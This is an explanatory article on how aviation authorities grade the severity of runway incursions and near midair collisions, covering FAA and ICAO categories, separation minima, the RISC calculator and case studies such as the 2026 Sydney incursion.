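# Severity Grades for Runway Incursions and Near Midair Collisions

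## What is a near collision, and why are near collisions graded?

A near collision in aviation is an event in which two aircraft, or an aircraft and a vehicle or person on a runway, come too close together without touching. These events vary widely in seriousness. Two airliners may pass slightly closer than the rules permit while a controller follows both on radar, or two light aircraft may miss each other by less than a wingspan because one pilot happened to look up. Aviation authorities sort near collisions into classes by seriousness, called severity grades. Several grading schemes are in use, and they do not all measure the same thing.

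### Separation in the air

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by prescribed distances called separation minima. A common standard is 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 m) vertically. Only one of the two is required, so an airliner may cross directly over another if it is 1,000 feet higher, and two airliners at the same altitude may fly side by side 5 nautical miles apart.

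The minimum separation varies with place and equipment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists its minima for controllers in *Section 5. Radar Separation*. Most traffic between airports needs 5 miles. Near an airport and within 40 miles of the radar antenna, 3 miles is usually enough, and aircraft lined up for the same runway may be as close as 2.5 miles under certain conditions. Wake turbulence can increase the distance, so a small aircraft flying low and slow behind one of the largest jets needs 8 miles. Vertical minima vary too. Airservices Australia, the country's air traffic provider, requires 1,000 feet up to an altitude of 29,000 feet and 2,000 feet above that, except in airspace with special rules for reduced spacing.

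A loss of separation happens only when both distances fall short at once, as the aviation safety site SKYbrary explains in *Loss of Separation*. European texts call this a separation minima infringement. *Separation minima infringements* (2025), from Switzerland's aviation regulator, FOCA, gives an everyday example. A private jet takes off behind a slower airliner on the same route and catches up until the two are briefly too close, and the controller tells the private jet to correct its path. The minima include a large margin, so aircraft can use up part of it, as these two did, without any prospect of a collision.

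It is easy to compute how much of the required separation two aircraft have lost. *IFR-IFR Loss of Separation*, a global indicator from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for civil aviation, uses a measure called achieved separation. "IFR" stands for instrument flight rules, under which all airliners fly. The analyst divides the actual vertical distance by the required one, does the same for the horizontal distance, and keeps the larger result. Two aircraft 600 feet apart vertically and 2 miles apart horizontally, where the minima are 1,000 feet and 5 miles, have 60 percent of the vertical minimum and 40 percent of the horizontal, so their achieved separation is 60 percent. ICAO separately counts events below two thirds.

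These distances are measured at the closest point of approach, the moment when the two parties were nearest to each other. They don't show how fast the parties were closing. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots and cover 5 nautical miles in 20 seconds. If one jet overtakes another with a speed advantage of 60 knots, closing the same 5 miles takes 5 minutes. In 1956 the American scientist John S. Morrel proposed dividing the distance by the rate of closure to estimate the time left, and collision warning systems still use time for this reason.

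Some near collisions breach no separation minimum, because in much of the airspace that light aircraft use, no controller separates them and pilots rely on looking out. Aviation has categories based on judgement for these events. An airprox is a situation in which a pilot or controller judges that the distance between aircraft may have compromised safety. The FAA classifies an event as a near midair collision (NMAC) if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other or a crew reported that a collision hazard existed.

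### The protected area of a runway

On the ground, only an aircraft, vehicle or person with a controller's permission may be on a runway at an airport with a control tower. The protected area extends past the pavement's edge to the holding position, the painted line where a taxiing aircraft must stop and wait, so a pilot who rolls a few metres over that line has entered the protected area.

ICAO's definition of a runway incursion therefore covers any occurrence at an aerodrome that involves "the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person" in the protected area of a surface meant for landing and take-off. The FAA adopted this wording effective October 1, 2007, and still uses it. According to the FAA's *Runway Safety Program* (2008), at least 20 different definitions were in use before November 2005, and the agency expected a single one to reveal the factors common to incursions worldwide.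 *Runway Incursion Mitigation Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Summary Report* (Healey, Debban and colleagues, 2026) also applies the definition to landings and take-offs on the wrong runway.

The change made the category much wider. Until then, the FAA had recorded an intrusion as a "surface incident" if no aircraft was in potential conflict with the intruder. Afterwards, both a mower on an empty runway and a jet that crossed in front of another jet on its take-off roll counted as incursions. The agency's annual runway safety report, FAA (2008), presented the larger body of data as the advantage of the new wording. However, totals from before and after the change are not comparable, and grades became more necessary because the number of incursions alone is now a poor measure of danger.

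### What normally prevents a collision

Several layers of protection can keep an error from becoming an accident. The first is the clearance, a controller's permission to fly a route, hold an altitude or enter a runway. Clearances that do not conflict keep two aircraft apart before either crew knows of the other. The controller then checks, on radar or from the tower window, that both crews follow their clearances.

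If the controller misses a conflict, a ground-based alert may catch it. For aircraft in flight, Short Term Conflict Alert software compares radar tracks and warns the controller. For runways, the largest US airports have surface surveillance, which the FAA's *Ending Serious Close Calls* describes as combining several data sources and giving tower controllers visual and audible alarms.

Airliners also carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works without any equipment on the ground. It tracks other aircraft through the replies of their transponders, the radio devices that report identity and altitude. When it detects an impending collision, it displays a resolution advisory, an instruction to the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that their instructions do not send both aircraft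 the same way. After TCAS, the only remaining safeguard is the pilots' lookout for other aircraft.

FAA (2022) describes the alarms as a cascade in which the onboard system acts only if the controller and the ground-based alerts have failed. A resolution advisory is therefore some evidence that the earlier safeguards failed, but it is imperfect because TCAS also issues advisories in safe situations, such as some approaches to parallel runways.

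Each layer has gaps. A pilot may see the other aircraft too late, or misjudge its path and turn the wrong way. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off or absent. The Global Action Plan for the Prevention of Airborne Conflict, an international industry initiative, warns that dependence on transponders may be a single point of failure that current safety assurance does not fully reflect (GAPPAC, 2026). TCAS gives no resolution advisories on a runway, so more depends on what crews and controllers notice. Some remedies are therefore simple. In November 2026, after accident investigators studied an incursion at New York's JFK airport that did not end in a crash, the FAA recommended that crews of charter and shared-ownership aircraft make spoken callouts when crossing a runway (AIN, *FAA Recommends Runway Crossing Callouts for Part 135 and 91K Operators*, 2026).

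Two aircraft on converging paths may still miss each other by chance after every layer of protection has failed. Several grading schemes are meant to separate these events from those in which people or equipment prevented a collision.

### Who grades, and for what purpose

National regulators grade many of these events. The FAA sorts runway incursions into four categories, from A (a collision was narrowly avoided) to D (no immediate safety consequences). Air navigation service providers, the organisations that employ the controllers, grade losses of separation and supply the figures for ICAO's indicator. One weakness is that the indicator includes only events for which the provider accepts at least part of the responsibility. ICAO also lists differences in providers' reporting methods as a limitation.

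Accident investigators, such as the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States, examine the causes of a small number of events in detail. They classify events more coarsely, mainly separating accidents from "serious incidents". The best-known independent board is the UK Airprox Board, where a panel that includes pilots and controllers assesses reported encounters in the air.

All this work is done because collisions are too rare for analysts to learn enough from them alone. In a review of collision avoidance systems, Katz (2025) plots the worldwide rate of midair collisions involving jet transports on a scale that ends at 0.1 per million flight hours, or one in ten million hours. Collisions do still happen. AIN (2026) reports that the US transport department's inspector general cited the midair collision over Washington, D.C., on January 29, 2025, among the events that keep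 safety concerns at the forefront, and Daleo (2026) describes a fatal runway incursion at New York's LaGuardia airport in March 2026. But an analyst who waited for such accidents would have only a handful of cases, each with its own peculiarities, and would learn from them only after people had died.

Incursions are common by comparison. The United States recorded more than 1,600 in 2025 (Ryan, 2026, *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*) and has recorded close to 1,700 a year since 2019 (Wilder, 2026, *FAA Runway Mitigation Program Shows Measurable Gains*). A single airport sees few of them, however, so the FAA tracks both their frequency and severity nationally (FAA, 2009).

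The programme that Healey and colleagues describe used the large number of incursion reports to find problem locations that no one could have found from accidents alone. FAA staff read 5,099 reports from 2007 to 2013, plotted the location of each event, and found 140 places on airfields where incursions clustered. Many had confusing layouts, such as a taxiway that led straight from the parking area onto a runway. Airports then rebuilt or re-marked some of these places. By 2024, 98 treated locations had on average 77 percent fewer incursions a year than before. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because places chosen for an unusually bad record tend to improve somewhat even if nobody changes them.

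The programme needed to know where each incursion happened and who had strayed, but most of its work did not require a severity grade. *Runway Incursion*, ICAO's guidance for safety managers, recommends tracking incursions by category because the distribution of severity helps an organisation set priorities. It also warns that a rise in reports may reflect a better reporting culture rather than a loss of safety, and that badly chosen targets can encourage people to report less.

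The number of incidents and their severity do not always change together. Reports of separation minima infringements in Swiss-managed airspace rose by 25 percent per 10,000 flights in 2024, even excluding a newly added category for wake turbulence, while their average severity fell. Canada's incursions reached a record 639 in the same year, yet The Canadian Press' *Runway safety incidents on the rise in Canada* (2026) reports that high-risk events have stayed at about one a year since 2018. In the United States, the 2025 total fell by about 1 percent while the two most serious categories grew, from a base of nine events. If the grades are sound, a reader who saw only the totals would have drawn the wrong conclusion in each country.

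Using near collisions to help prevent collisions assumes that the two have largely the same causes. If they do, even harmless incursions provide information about how the next fatal one could happen. If minor events mostly arise in ways that could never end in an accident, counting them is much less useful, and it matters much more to have a grade that identifies the dangerous minority.

### Three things a grade can measure

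A grader can judge severity by how close the parties came, measured by distance and perhaps speed. A grader can also judge it by how the collision was avoided, such as whether the controller resolved the conflict in good time, a pilot had to swerve, or nobody did anything and the aircraft missed anyway. ICAO's indicator for losses of separation includes this breakdown, by controller, pilot or neither. A third approach is to consider the accident that could have followed, and give more weight to a conflict between two full airliners than to one between two gliders. One European scheme uses this last approach.

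People ordinarily use "severity" both for the harm a collision causes and for how close an event came to a collision. GAPPAC calls the severity of midair collisions extreme, referring to the loss of aircraft and lives. The FAA's most severe category of runway incursion is for those in which a collision nearly happened, regardless of how many people were aboard.

An event over Belgium shows how much the measures can differ. On February 23, 2018, an Embraer 195 and an Airbus A320 were on their departure routes from Brussels when a controller turned the Embraer away from a third aircraft and into conflict with the Airbus. The ground alert and TCAS both activated, but only one of the two crews followed its TCAS instruction. The summary in SKYbrary's *Accident and Serious Incident Reports* gives the minimum separation as an estimated 400 feet vertically when the aircraft were 1.36 nautical miles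 apart, and attributes the conflict to an error by a supervised trainee controller.

By distance, this was a clear but fairly moderate breach. The aircraft were 400 feet apart vertically, 40 percent of the 1,000-foot minimum, and 1.36 nautical miles (more than 8,000 feet) apart horizontally, some sixteen times the 500 feet that the FAA uses for a near midair collision. The way the conflict ended looks worse, because the controller's instruction had created it, the situation had reached the system of last resort, and one crew did not do what that system required. A grader could still give some credit for the crew that did. The possible consequences were near the top of any scale, since a collision between two airliners would probably have killed everyone aboard both.

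Small changes to the story would change one measure without affecting the others. If both crews had followed their instructions and the aircraft had still passed at the same distance, the event would have been better controlled, but it would have been just as close and put as many lives at stake. If two-seat training aircraft had flown the same tracks with the same alarms and responses, only the number of lives at stake would have changed.

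## How does a runway incursion get its severity category?

ICAO publishes a scale of five severity categories, A to E, for conflicts on a runway, and the United States and Australia both use it. The scale mainly grades how close the parties came and what it took to keep them apart.

The FAA order that governs US practice, *Runway Safety* (2021), defines each category and gives an example. Category A covers narrowly avoided collisions. In its example, a controller clears an aircraft for take-off, mistakenly believing that the previous arrival has left the runway. The departing crew hears the other pilot say that the arriving aircraft is still on the runway, aborts the take-off, swerves and misses it by 10 feet. Category B events have a significant potential for collision and may call for a time-critical response, as when a light aircraft that had just lifted off passed 150 feet above a Cessna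 that had entered the runway without permission.

A Category C incursion leaves ample time or distance to avoid a collision. The FAA's example is a Boeing 737 that missed its hold line and stopped on a runway while an Airbus A330 took off and passed 400 feet above it. The Airbus crew never noticed the 737. The Category D example is a pilot who mistakenly crosses a hold line when no one else is nearby. The FAA's performance figures count incursions that end in a collision as Category A.

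Category E is for events that assessors cannot grade because the evidence is missing or contradictory. In the FAA's example, a pilot reports a pedestrian on the runway during a night take-off, pilot and pedestrian give very different estimates of the distance between them, and nobody in the tower could have seen them. The order defines E and requires assessors to use it when data are insufficient, but the FAA's public web page *Runway Incursions* lists only A to D. The FAA does not explain the omission. One plausible reason is that the page lists the categories by increasing severity, and an event of unknown severity has no place in that sequence.

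### Where the categories came from

The scale began in the United States. Until 2001 the FAA counted incursions, calculated their rate, and attributed each one to a controller, a pilot, or a driver or pedestrian, but it did not measure how dangerous they were. This mattered because the annual count had risen from 321 in 1999 to 431 in 2000. In its first review of severity, FAA (2001), the agency asked a team of government and industry analysts to read the reports of all 1,369 incursions at US airports with control towers from 1997 through 2000.

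The team reconstructed each event as far as the records allowed and, for the 32 busiest airports, plotted the locations on airport diagrams. It left out ten reports that had too little information to grade. When a report had limited information, the team chose the more severe category, so the totals for A and B probably include some events that the team would have graded as less severe with fuller records.

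The team put 90 events (including three collisions) in Category A, 169 in B, 478 in C and 622 in D. Almost all of the increase in 2000 was in C and D, while A and B together went from 65 to 68. The FAA thought that greater awareness had probably led people to report minor events they would previously have ignored. The 32 busiest airports had only a slightly higher rate of minor incursions than the rest, but about twice the rate of A and B events.

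The reviewers judged each incursion on five dimensions, using a description of what each dimension looked like in each category.

| Dimension | D | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available reaction time | Not a factor | Enough for a smooth, unplanned action | Barely enough for an emergency action | None |
| Evasive or corrective action | Unnecessary | Advisable | Essential and time-critical | Radical, and the only reason there was no collision |
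| Environmental conditions | Good | Fair | Marginal | Poor |
| Speed | Slow | Moderate | High | Extreme |
| Proximity | Parties did not approach each other | Approached at low or moderate speed | Approached at high speed | Narrowly missed at high speed |

An incursion did not have to match every row of the table; otherwise, no near miss in clear weather could have been an A. The table gives no distances in feet or times in seconds, so grades depended heavily on the reviewers' judgement. The original description of speed also mentioned the damage, injury or loss of life that a collision could cause. The FAA's current list of factors includes nothing equivalent.

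The FAA soon made grading routine, and a July 2002 order (FAA, 2002) included an appendix on categorising individual incursions. Australian investigators used the same scale to compare Australian incursions with American ones. They put 1 percent of the Australian incursions from 1997 to 2001 in Category A and 7 percent in Category B, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Analyzing Runway Incursion Severity Helps Identify Solutions* (2004).

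ICAO then made the scheme international. ICAO's *Fighting Runway Incursions* dates the organization's definition of an incursion to 2004 and its prevention manual to 2007. ICAO later added severity A incursions to the serious incidents listed in Annex 13, its rules for accident investigation. The FAA put ICAO's category wording into its own order in September 2009 through the notice *Change to Runway Incursion Definition and Classification* (2009).

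The new wording changed what the letters mean. The old Category A applied only when participants had to "take extreme action to narrowly avoid a collision". The present definition requires only that they narrowly avoided one. If two aircraft miss each other by ten feet and neither crew notices, the incident easily fits the new wording, but it fits the old wording only if the grader interprets it loosely. Category C used to require both ample time and ample distance, and now either is enough.

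The boundary between C and D also moved. In an example from the 2001 review, a taxiing aircraft stops with its nose just over the hold line, usually 175 feet from the runway, while another is a quarter of a mile from landing. The controller sends the arriving aircraft around. In 2001 the FAA described this event as having little or no chance of collision, the wording of Category D. Its present guidelines normally reserve D for incursions that involve only one party, and suggest C when the intruder stops more than 100 feet from the runway's edge. The same event would now probably be a C, so C and D totals that span the change mix two standards.

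### The six factors

The current order lists six factors that assessors should consider. Two of them, the geometry of the encounter and factors that affect system performance, were not among the five dimensions of 2001. Speed is no longer a separate item, although it still affects the assessment through reaction time. The FAA's public page still lists the original five dimensions.

Some of the FAA's severity factors are fixed when the incursion begins, and others are known only when it is over. In *Strengthening air traffic safety management by moving from outcome-based towards risk-based evaluation*, Stroeve, Som and colleagues (2016) instead estimate how likely a collision is from the state at the moment of the incursion, such as a small aircraft whose pilots are lost entering a runway where a large aircraft is landing in good visibility.

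**Proximity.** Assessors take the closest distance between the two parties from the most reliable source. A shorter distance makes the category more severe. If both parties are on the ground, assessors use the horizontal distance, and if one flies directly over the other, they use the vertical distance. On intersecting runways, they use each aircraft's distance from the intersection. They don't count closeness that a pilot creates on purpose, such as by taxiing nearer to the other aircraft. The closest distance is known only once the event is over.

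The severity of a runway incursion depends partly on the geometry of the encounter. An incursion is more severe when both aircraft are on the same runway than when one is still approaching it. Head-on encounters are more severe than those in which both aircraft move in the same direction, because the gap closes faster. Assessors can usually identify the geometry from the moment the incursion begins, although a turn or go-around may change it.

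The more drastic the evasive or corrective action, the more it adds to the severity. ICAO's model report form has boxes for a cancelled take-off clearance, a rejected take-off, an early or delayed rotation (the moment the pilot raises the nose to lift off), an abrupt stop, a swerve and a missed approach. The person reporting also enters the distance rolled for a rejected take-off and the distance to the runway threshold for a missed approach.

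The FAA illustrates the rule with two rejected take-offs, rating one after a 300-foot roll as more severe than one after a roll of less than 30 feet. The physics supports this ranking. If an aircraft accelerates steadily at *a*, its speed after a distance *s* is √(2*as*). At 2 metres per second squared, it reaches about 12 knots after 30 feet and 37 knots after 300 feet. The faster aircraft has ten times the energy to lose and needs about ten times the distance to stop, with less runway ahead of it.

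The evasive action factor is known only at the end of the event, and it depends on somebody noticing the danger. In the FAA's Category C example, the A330 crew took no action because they did not know the 737 was there, but there was plenty of room. In a closer encounter, unaware crews would also have no manoeuvre to report, and the grade would have to come from the other factors. The 2001 descriptions dealt with this problem by also counting action that someone should have taken, but the current order mentions only action that someone took.

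Severity depends partly on the available reaction time. A heavy aircraft that goes around at the runway threshold makes a more severe event than a small one that goes around a mile out. At 70 knots, the small aircraft is still about 50 seconds from the threshold, while the heavy aircraft has no time left. The aircraft's speeds and positions at the start set an upper limit on the time available, but how much of it remained when a controller or pilot noticed the conflict becomes clear only later.

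**Environmental conditions.** Poor visibility, rain and ice, which are known at the start, may raise the category. The FAA reasons that people respond less predictably when they see less, and that a wet or icy runway lengthens the stopping distance.

**Factors that affect system performance** include communication failures, such as a microphone stuck in the transmitting position, which blocks the frequency, and errors, such as a controller's failure to correct a pilot who repeats an instruction wrongly. Some of these factors help cause the incursion, while others interfere with the attempt to resolve it.

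The last two factors affect the grade differently from proximity. If fog delayed a pilot's braking, the closest distance already reflects that delay. Raising the category again because of the fog gives weight to how much worse the event could have been. The order assigns no weights to the factors, so each assessor must decide how much fog should count against a comfortable distance.

### How the FAA's team reaches a decision

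Control tower staff first file a report of any possible incursion. The FAA's quality assurance staff screen each report and forward it to the agency's Runway Safety group, which decides whether the event meets the definition of an incursion and gathers the evidence. The evidence can include recordings of radio calls, replays of ground surveillance, statements from pilots and drivers, and an airport diagram marked with the relevant distances.

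The evidence required depends on the event. A preliminary report is usually enough when only one aircraft was involved. When there were two parties and the reported separation was under 4,000 feet, the team must have the surveillance replay, if one exists, before grading the event. For a potential category A or B event, the Runway Safety group also receives any pilot statements, and its staff may join the investigators on site.

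The Runway Incursion Assessment Team then normally meets every week. Its members come from three parts of the FAA, and each part has one vote. The air traffic organisation sends people with experience as tower controllers, Flight Standards sends aviation safety inspectors, and the Office of Airports sends people with a background in airport inspection or operations. Members from the same part must agree before the vote. If the three parts do not reach consensus, the manager of the Runway Safety group decides. The manager may also review any grade within 30 days, after which it becomes final.

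A few guidelines limit the team's discretion. An incursion with a single party is a D by default, and an aircraft a mile or more from the runway threshold does not count as a party. The team should expect to assign an A if two parties on or above the runway came within 100 feet of each other, and a C if they stayed at least 2,000 feet apart horizontally or 200 feet vertically. Between those limits, the members use their judgement.

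### ICAO's calculator

ICAO offers a more mechanical method, the Runway Incursion Severity Classification (RISC) calculator. According to SKYbrary's *Runway Incursion Severity Risk Calculator* (2022), it is meant to assess severity consistently so that countries can share comparable data.

The user first picks the type of scenario that matches the event, such as an aircraft taking off towards another that is crossing the runway, and then enters the closest horizontal or vertical distance. For each combination of scenario and distance, experts have already chosen two ratings, one for the most favourable other circumstances and one for the least favourable. These circumstances, called moderating factors, include visibility, the state of the runway and the pilots' manoeuvres. The calculator uses the actual circumstances to place the event between the two ratings.

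Suppose, using invented numbers, that D is 1, C is 2, B is 3 and A is 4, and that for a certain scenario with a closest distance of 500 feet, the experts rated the best circumstances 2 and the worst 4. If the actual circumstances lie a fraction *w* of the way from best to worst, the score is 2 + *w* × (4 − 2). With a dry runway, clear weather and no abrupt manoeuvre, *w* is 0 and the event is a C. If the circumstances are halfway to the worst, *w* is 0.5 and the score is 3, which is a B.

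Distance and scenario therefore set the range of possible ratings, and the moderating factors determine where the event falls within it. If the experts chose the same rating for the best and worst circumstances, those factors cannot change the result. The result still depends on expert judgement, but the experts made their judgements once, when they set the ratings, rather than separately for each incursion.

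ICAO does not appear to have replaced the calculator with a newer procedure. The overview page *ICAO Doc 9870 Manual on the Prevention of Runway Incursions* still lists the 2007 first edition of the manual, with the calculator as an appendix. In November 2020 ICAO published a chapter on runway safety in its procedures for aerodromes, but according to ICAO's *Global Runway Safety Action Plan* (2024), that chapter covers subjects such as causal factors, local safety teams and places with repeated incursions.

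The position in the United States is less settled. In the October 2021 revision of its order, the FAA called the team's procedure a "legacy process" and introduced an automated system, Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA). But the agency's record of the order, *Runway Safety Program with Change 1 and 2* (2013), lists the order as active, and US totals for 2025 still sort incursions into the lettered categories.

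ARIA works at airports with ground surveillance. It measures the potential risk when aircraft or vehicles come near one another and flags events for staff to review. It does this whether or not anyone broke a rule, so it can flag two aircraft that came dangerously close while both were following their clearances. Such an event might never receive a letter under the older scheme.

### Sydney, 27 July 2026

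An event at Sydney Airport shows how much the category can depend on factors other than distance. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national accident investigator, published a detailed timeline in its preliminary report, *Air traffic control procedural error and serious runway incursion* (2026).

A Qantas Boeing 737 with 154 people aboard had landed on one of Sydney's two parallel runways and had to cross the other, runway 34 Left, to reach its parking bay. It waited on runway 25, which intersects 34 Left. A QantasLink Dash 8, a turboprop with 55 people aboard, was about to land on 34 Left. Dash 8s normally leave that runway by rapid exit B9, but the controller had cleared this one to roll through to an exit near the far end, beyond where the 737 was waiting.

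The runway controller then handed over to a colleague and went on a scheduled break. The briefing lasted 25 seconds and covered both the roll-through and the waiting 737. The Dash 8 touched down at 8:14:49, seven seconds after the briefing ended. That colleague saw it slowing and assumed it would take B9. At 8:15:01 the new controller told the ground controller to send the 737 across, then switched off the stop bar, a row of red lights that marks the holding point. The 737 began to move at about 8:15:08.

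Three seconds later the Dash 8 passed B9 at about 88 knots and continued towards the intersection. The ground controller cancelled the 737's crossing while its crew was still reading back the clearance, and pilots normally cannot hear calls on a frequency while they are transmitting on it. At 8:15:19 both controllers told the aircraft to stop immediately. The Dash 8's brakes came on five seconds later, and its reverse thrust three seconds after that. The 737 passed the stop bar, but both aircraft stopped short of the intersection, about 120 metres (390 feet) apart.

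Xinhua's *Near miss between aircraft on Sydney Airport runway* (2026) reports that the ATSB assessed the event as Category A, the first at Sydney and the third in Australia since 2003. The ATSB did not explain that rating in its preliminary report, which classifies the event as a serious incident and a near collision and leaves all analysis to the final report. The reasons below are therefore inferences from the timeline, checked against the factors in the FAA's order, which does not bind Australian investigators.

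The FAA expects an A at 100 feet and a C at 2,000 feet, so the 390-foot gap does not by itself produce an A. Other FAA guidelines point towards a lower grade. For intersecting runways, they use each aircraft's distance to the intersection, which the 737 never reached. The expected category would be C if the 737 stopped more than 100 feet from the edge of 34 Left, but the ATSB does not give that distance. It does report that no alarm sounded in the tower, because the 737 had not crossed the line on the surveillance display that marks the protected runway.

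Reaction time supports an A much better. Eleven seconds passed between the 737's first movement and the instruction to stop, and the first attempt to halt it may have gone unheard. At its speed when passing B9, the Dash 8 would have covered the final 120 metres in about three seconds. The geometry also supports a high category, since the two paths met at nearly a right angle and the Dash 8 was already on the ground, where going around is much harder than in the air.

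The evidence on evasive action is incomplete. The Dash 8's crew used brakes and reverse thrust after the call to stop, but the captain told investigators that the aircraft was already slowing. Crews routinely use both when landing, so their use does not prove an emergency stop. The ATSB has obtained comparison data on the braking force. The comparison could have decided whether the event was an A under the old American wording, which required extreme action, but it matters less under ICAO's present wording.

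System performance counts towards a higher grade, because the new controller did not act on the information about the roll-through and the cancellation overlapped with the crew's reply. Weather does not affect the grade here, because visibility was more than 10 kilometres, the wind was light, and nobody reported the conditions as a contributing factor.

The case for an A therefore rests mainly on the short time available and the Dash 8's speed, while the known distances could also fit a lower category. The ATSB expects to publish its final report in the second quarter of 2027. Its analysis of the braking should show how much of the remaining margin came from the crew's response to the call to stop.

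## How are near midair collisions graded?

Assessors of runway incursions start with a painted line that somebody should not have crossed. There is no such line in the air, so much depends on how an authority decides which encounters to grade. In the United States, people who report encounters and engineers who build collision avoidance equipment define "near midair collision" (NMAC) differently.

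For reporting purposes, the FAA's *Air Traffic Incidents* defines a near midair collision as an encounter in which aircraft come less than 500 feet apart or a crew reports a collision hazard. *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), a briefing for the US Congress, explained that the FAA accepted a crew member's belief that a near miss had occurred, regardless of the actual separation. Controllers do not treat a casual remark as a report, and the FAA tells pilots to say, "I wish to report a near midair collision."

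Engineers define an NMAC purely by distance. It occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment, whether or not anyone notices. These limits form a flat cylinder around an aircraft, 1,000 feet across and 200 feet deep, that no other aircraft should enter.

A computer can check whether an encounter meets this definition, so engineers can test equipment such as TCAS on large numbers of simulated encounters. Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built models of such encounters from radar data, according to *AI-Driven Modeling of Near-Mid-Air Collisions* (2026). An engineer can run every encounter with and without the equipment, then divide the number of NMACs with it by the number without it to get the risk ratio. If 200 simulated encounters end in an NMAC without the equipment and 20 do with it, the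 risk ratio is 0.1. Those 20 may include encounters that became dangerous only because of the equipment's instructions. Tang and colleagues, whose work the same paper summarises, found in simulations that TCAS can cause collisions when several aircraft are close together.

Many encounters meet the FAA's definition of an NMAC but not the engineers'. If one light aircraft passes 300 feet directly above another, the pilots have an NMAC to report, but the upper aircraft never enters the cylinder. The same is true when an airliner crew reports a hazard from an aircraft half a mile away. Encounters that meet only the engineers' definition are very rare, because two aircraft inside the cylinder can be at most about 510 feet apart (√(500² + 100²)).

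### The FAA's hazard classes

An inspector from Flight Standards, the branch of the FAA that oversees pilots and airlines, investigates each reported NMAC. The pilot should report how far apart the aircraft were at first sighting and at their closest point, how long the other aircraft was in sight before any evasive action, and how drastic that action was. The inspector can compare this account with radar data, radio recordings and interviews.

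For decades, inspectors sorted near midair collisions into three hazard classes, which the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* (2016) defines. In a critical event, chance rather than a pilot's action prevented the collision, and a separation of less than 100 feet counts as critical. A potential event would probably have ended in a collision if neither pilot had acted, and the separation is usually less than 500 feet. In a no hazard event, the aircraft's directions and altitudes made a collision improbable whatever the pilots did. Reports with too little evidence, unusual circumstances or an unfinished investigation remain unclassified.

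Whether an event is graded potential depends on what would have happened if something had been different, so an inspector cannot assign the grade from distance alone. Suppose two light aircraft pass 300 feet apart. If they were flying straight at each other until one pilot turned away, the event is potential. If they were on parallel courses all along, the same distance may not be a hazard. To tell these cases apart, the inspector has to work out where the aircraft would have gone without the turn.

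Critical ranks above potential, even though a potential event is defined as one that would probably have been a collision if a pilot had not acted. The ranking makes sense if the grade partly reflects how much control the pilots had, because in a critical event only luck kept the aircraft apart.

Published versions of the classes combine distance and chance differently. Moore described a critical event as one with less than 100 feet of separation. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of Reported Near Mid-Air Collisions in the New York Metropolitan Airspace* (2008) also requires that the aircraft avoided collision by chance. If a pilot dives to avoid another aircraft and clears it by 60 feet, the event is therefore critical under Moore's description but potential under the Inspector General's.

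The grades do not fit some encounters that neither crew notices. Suppose two aircraft cross 300 feet apart while both crews are looking elsewhere. The distance is too large for the Inspector General's "critical" class. The event cannot be "potential" either, because nobody acted and the aircraft still missed. The only class left is "no hazard," which fits poorly because every safeguard failed.

### A jet and a glider near New York

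The Inspector General's review covers five NMACs that airline crews reported around New York in May 2007. On May 5, a Continental Express jet under radar control came close to a glider. Both were flying legally in Class E airspace, where controllers direct some aircraft and the pilots of others rely on looking out for traffic. A controller had earlier mentioned glider activity to the crew, but the glider did not show up on radar until the last second, and TCAS could not have detected it because it had no transponder.

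The jet's pilot saw the glider directly ahead and descended at once. The two aircraft came within about 200 feet of each other, and the pilot said that without the descent a collision would have been imminent. The FAA's inspector rated the event "potential".

That rating depends heavily on when the pilot saw the glider. If the jet accelerated downwards at half the acceleration of gravity, about 16 feet per second squared, it would have descended ½ × 16 × *t*² feet after *t* seconds. By this rough calculation, it would have taken 5 seconds to descend 200 feet, and at 200 knots it would have travelled about 1,700 feet in that time. If the descent produced the whole gap, the pilot must have seen the glider from at least 1,700 feet or so away.

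But the review also describes the glider as within 200 feet when the pilot saw it. At 200 knots, that would have left about 0.6 seconds, enough to descend less than 3 feet, so the pilot would have escaped by luck. More likely, 200 feet was the closest distance and the pilot saw the glider earlier. Still, the inspector had to decide whether to credit the pilot or chance based on a few seconds that only the pilot could describe.

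The inspectors rated the other four events "no hazard". One of them involved a helicopter that took off from a pad behind a terminal at JFK airport and turned towards a runway from which an American Eagle flight was departing. The airline crew was startled, but the helicopter's pilot had the jet in sight throughout and never crossed the runway. The report still led the airport and the operator to agree that helicopters would turn left after take-off when that runway was in use.

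All four no hazard events stayed in the FAA's database as near midair collisions (NMACs) because the agency had no procedure for removing them. Of 66 NMACs in fiscal year 2007, 16 were no hazard events. The Office of Inspector General thought that the term "near midair collision" misled the public and could hide a trend in the most dangerous encounters. It recommended that the FAA reclassify harmless events, change the definition or find a new name. The FAA agreed and planned to make any change by October 2008.

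### The classes today

The FAA's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Notification, Investigation, and Reporting* (2021), the order that governs these investigations, still treats a crew's statement that a hazard existed as enough to define a near midair collision (NMAC). The classes have changed, and inspectors now rate the risk of collision as A (critical), B (potential), C (low potential), D (no potential) or E (unknown potential). Judging by their names, C and D split the old "no hazard" class. The order refers inspectors to a separate handbook for detailed guidance. It also lists any NMAC report with evasive action among the significant events that air traffic staff must review, so a pilot's manoeuvre matters even before an inspector assigns a class.

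The published counts use the older classes:

| Hazard class | 1985 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 180 | 14 | 28 |
| Potential | 423 | 78 | 95 |
| No hazard | 133 | 20 | 32 |
| Unclassified | 22 | 25 | 24 |
| Total | 758 | 137 | 179 |

Critical events made up 24 percent of reports in 1985, 10 percent in 2005 and 16 percent in 2015. The 2005 and 2015 shares rest on small numbers, and critical events rose from 15 in 2013 to 27 in 2014. The figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* (2012) listed 138 reports for 2005, including 75 potential and 29 unclassified. The later edition lists three more potential events and four fewer unclassified ones, possibly because inspectors finished some cases late.

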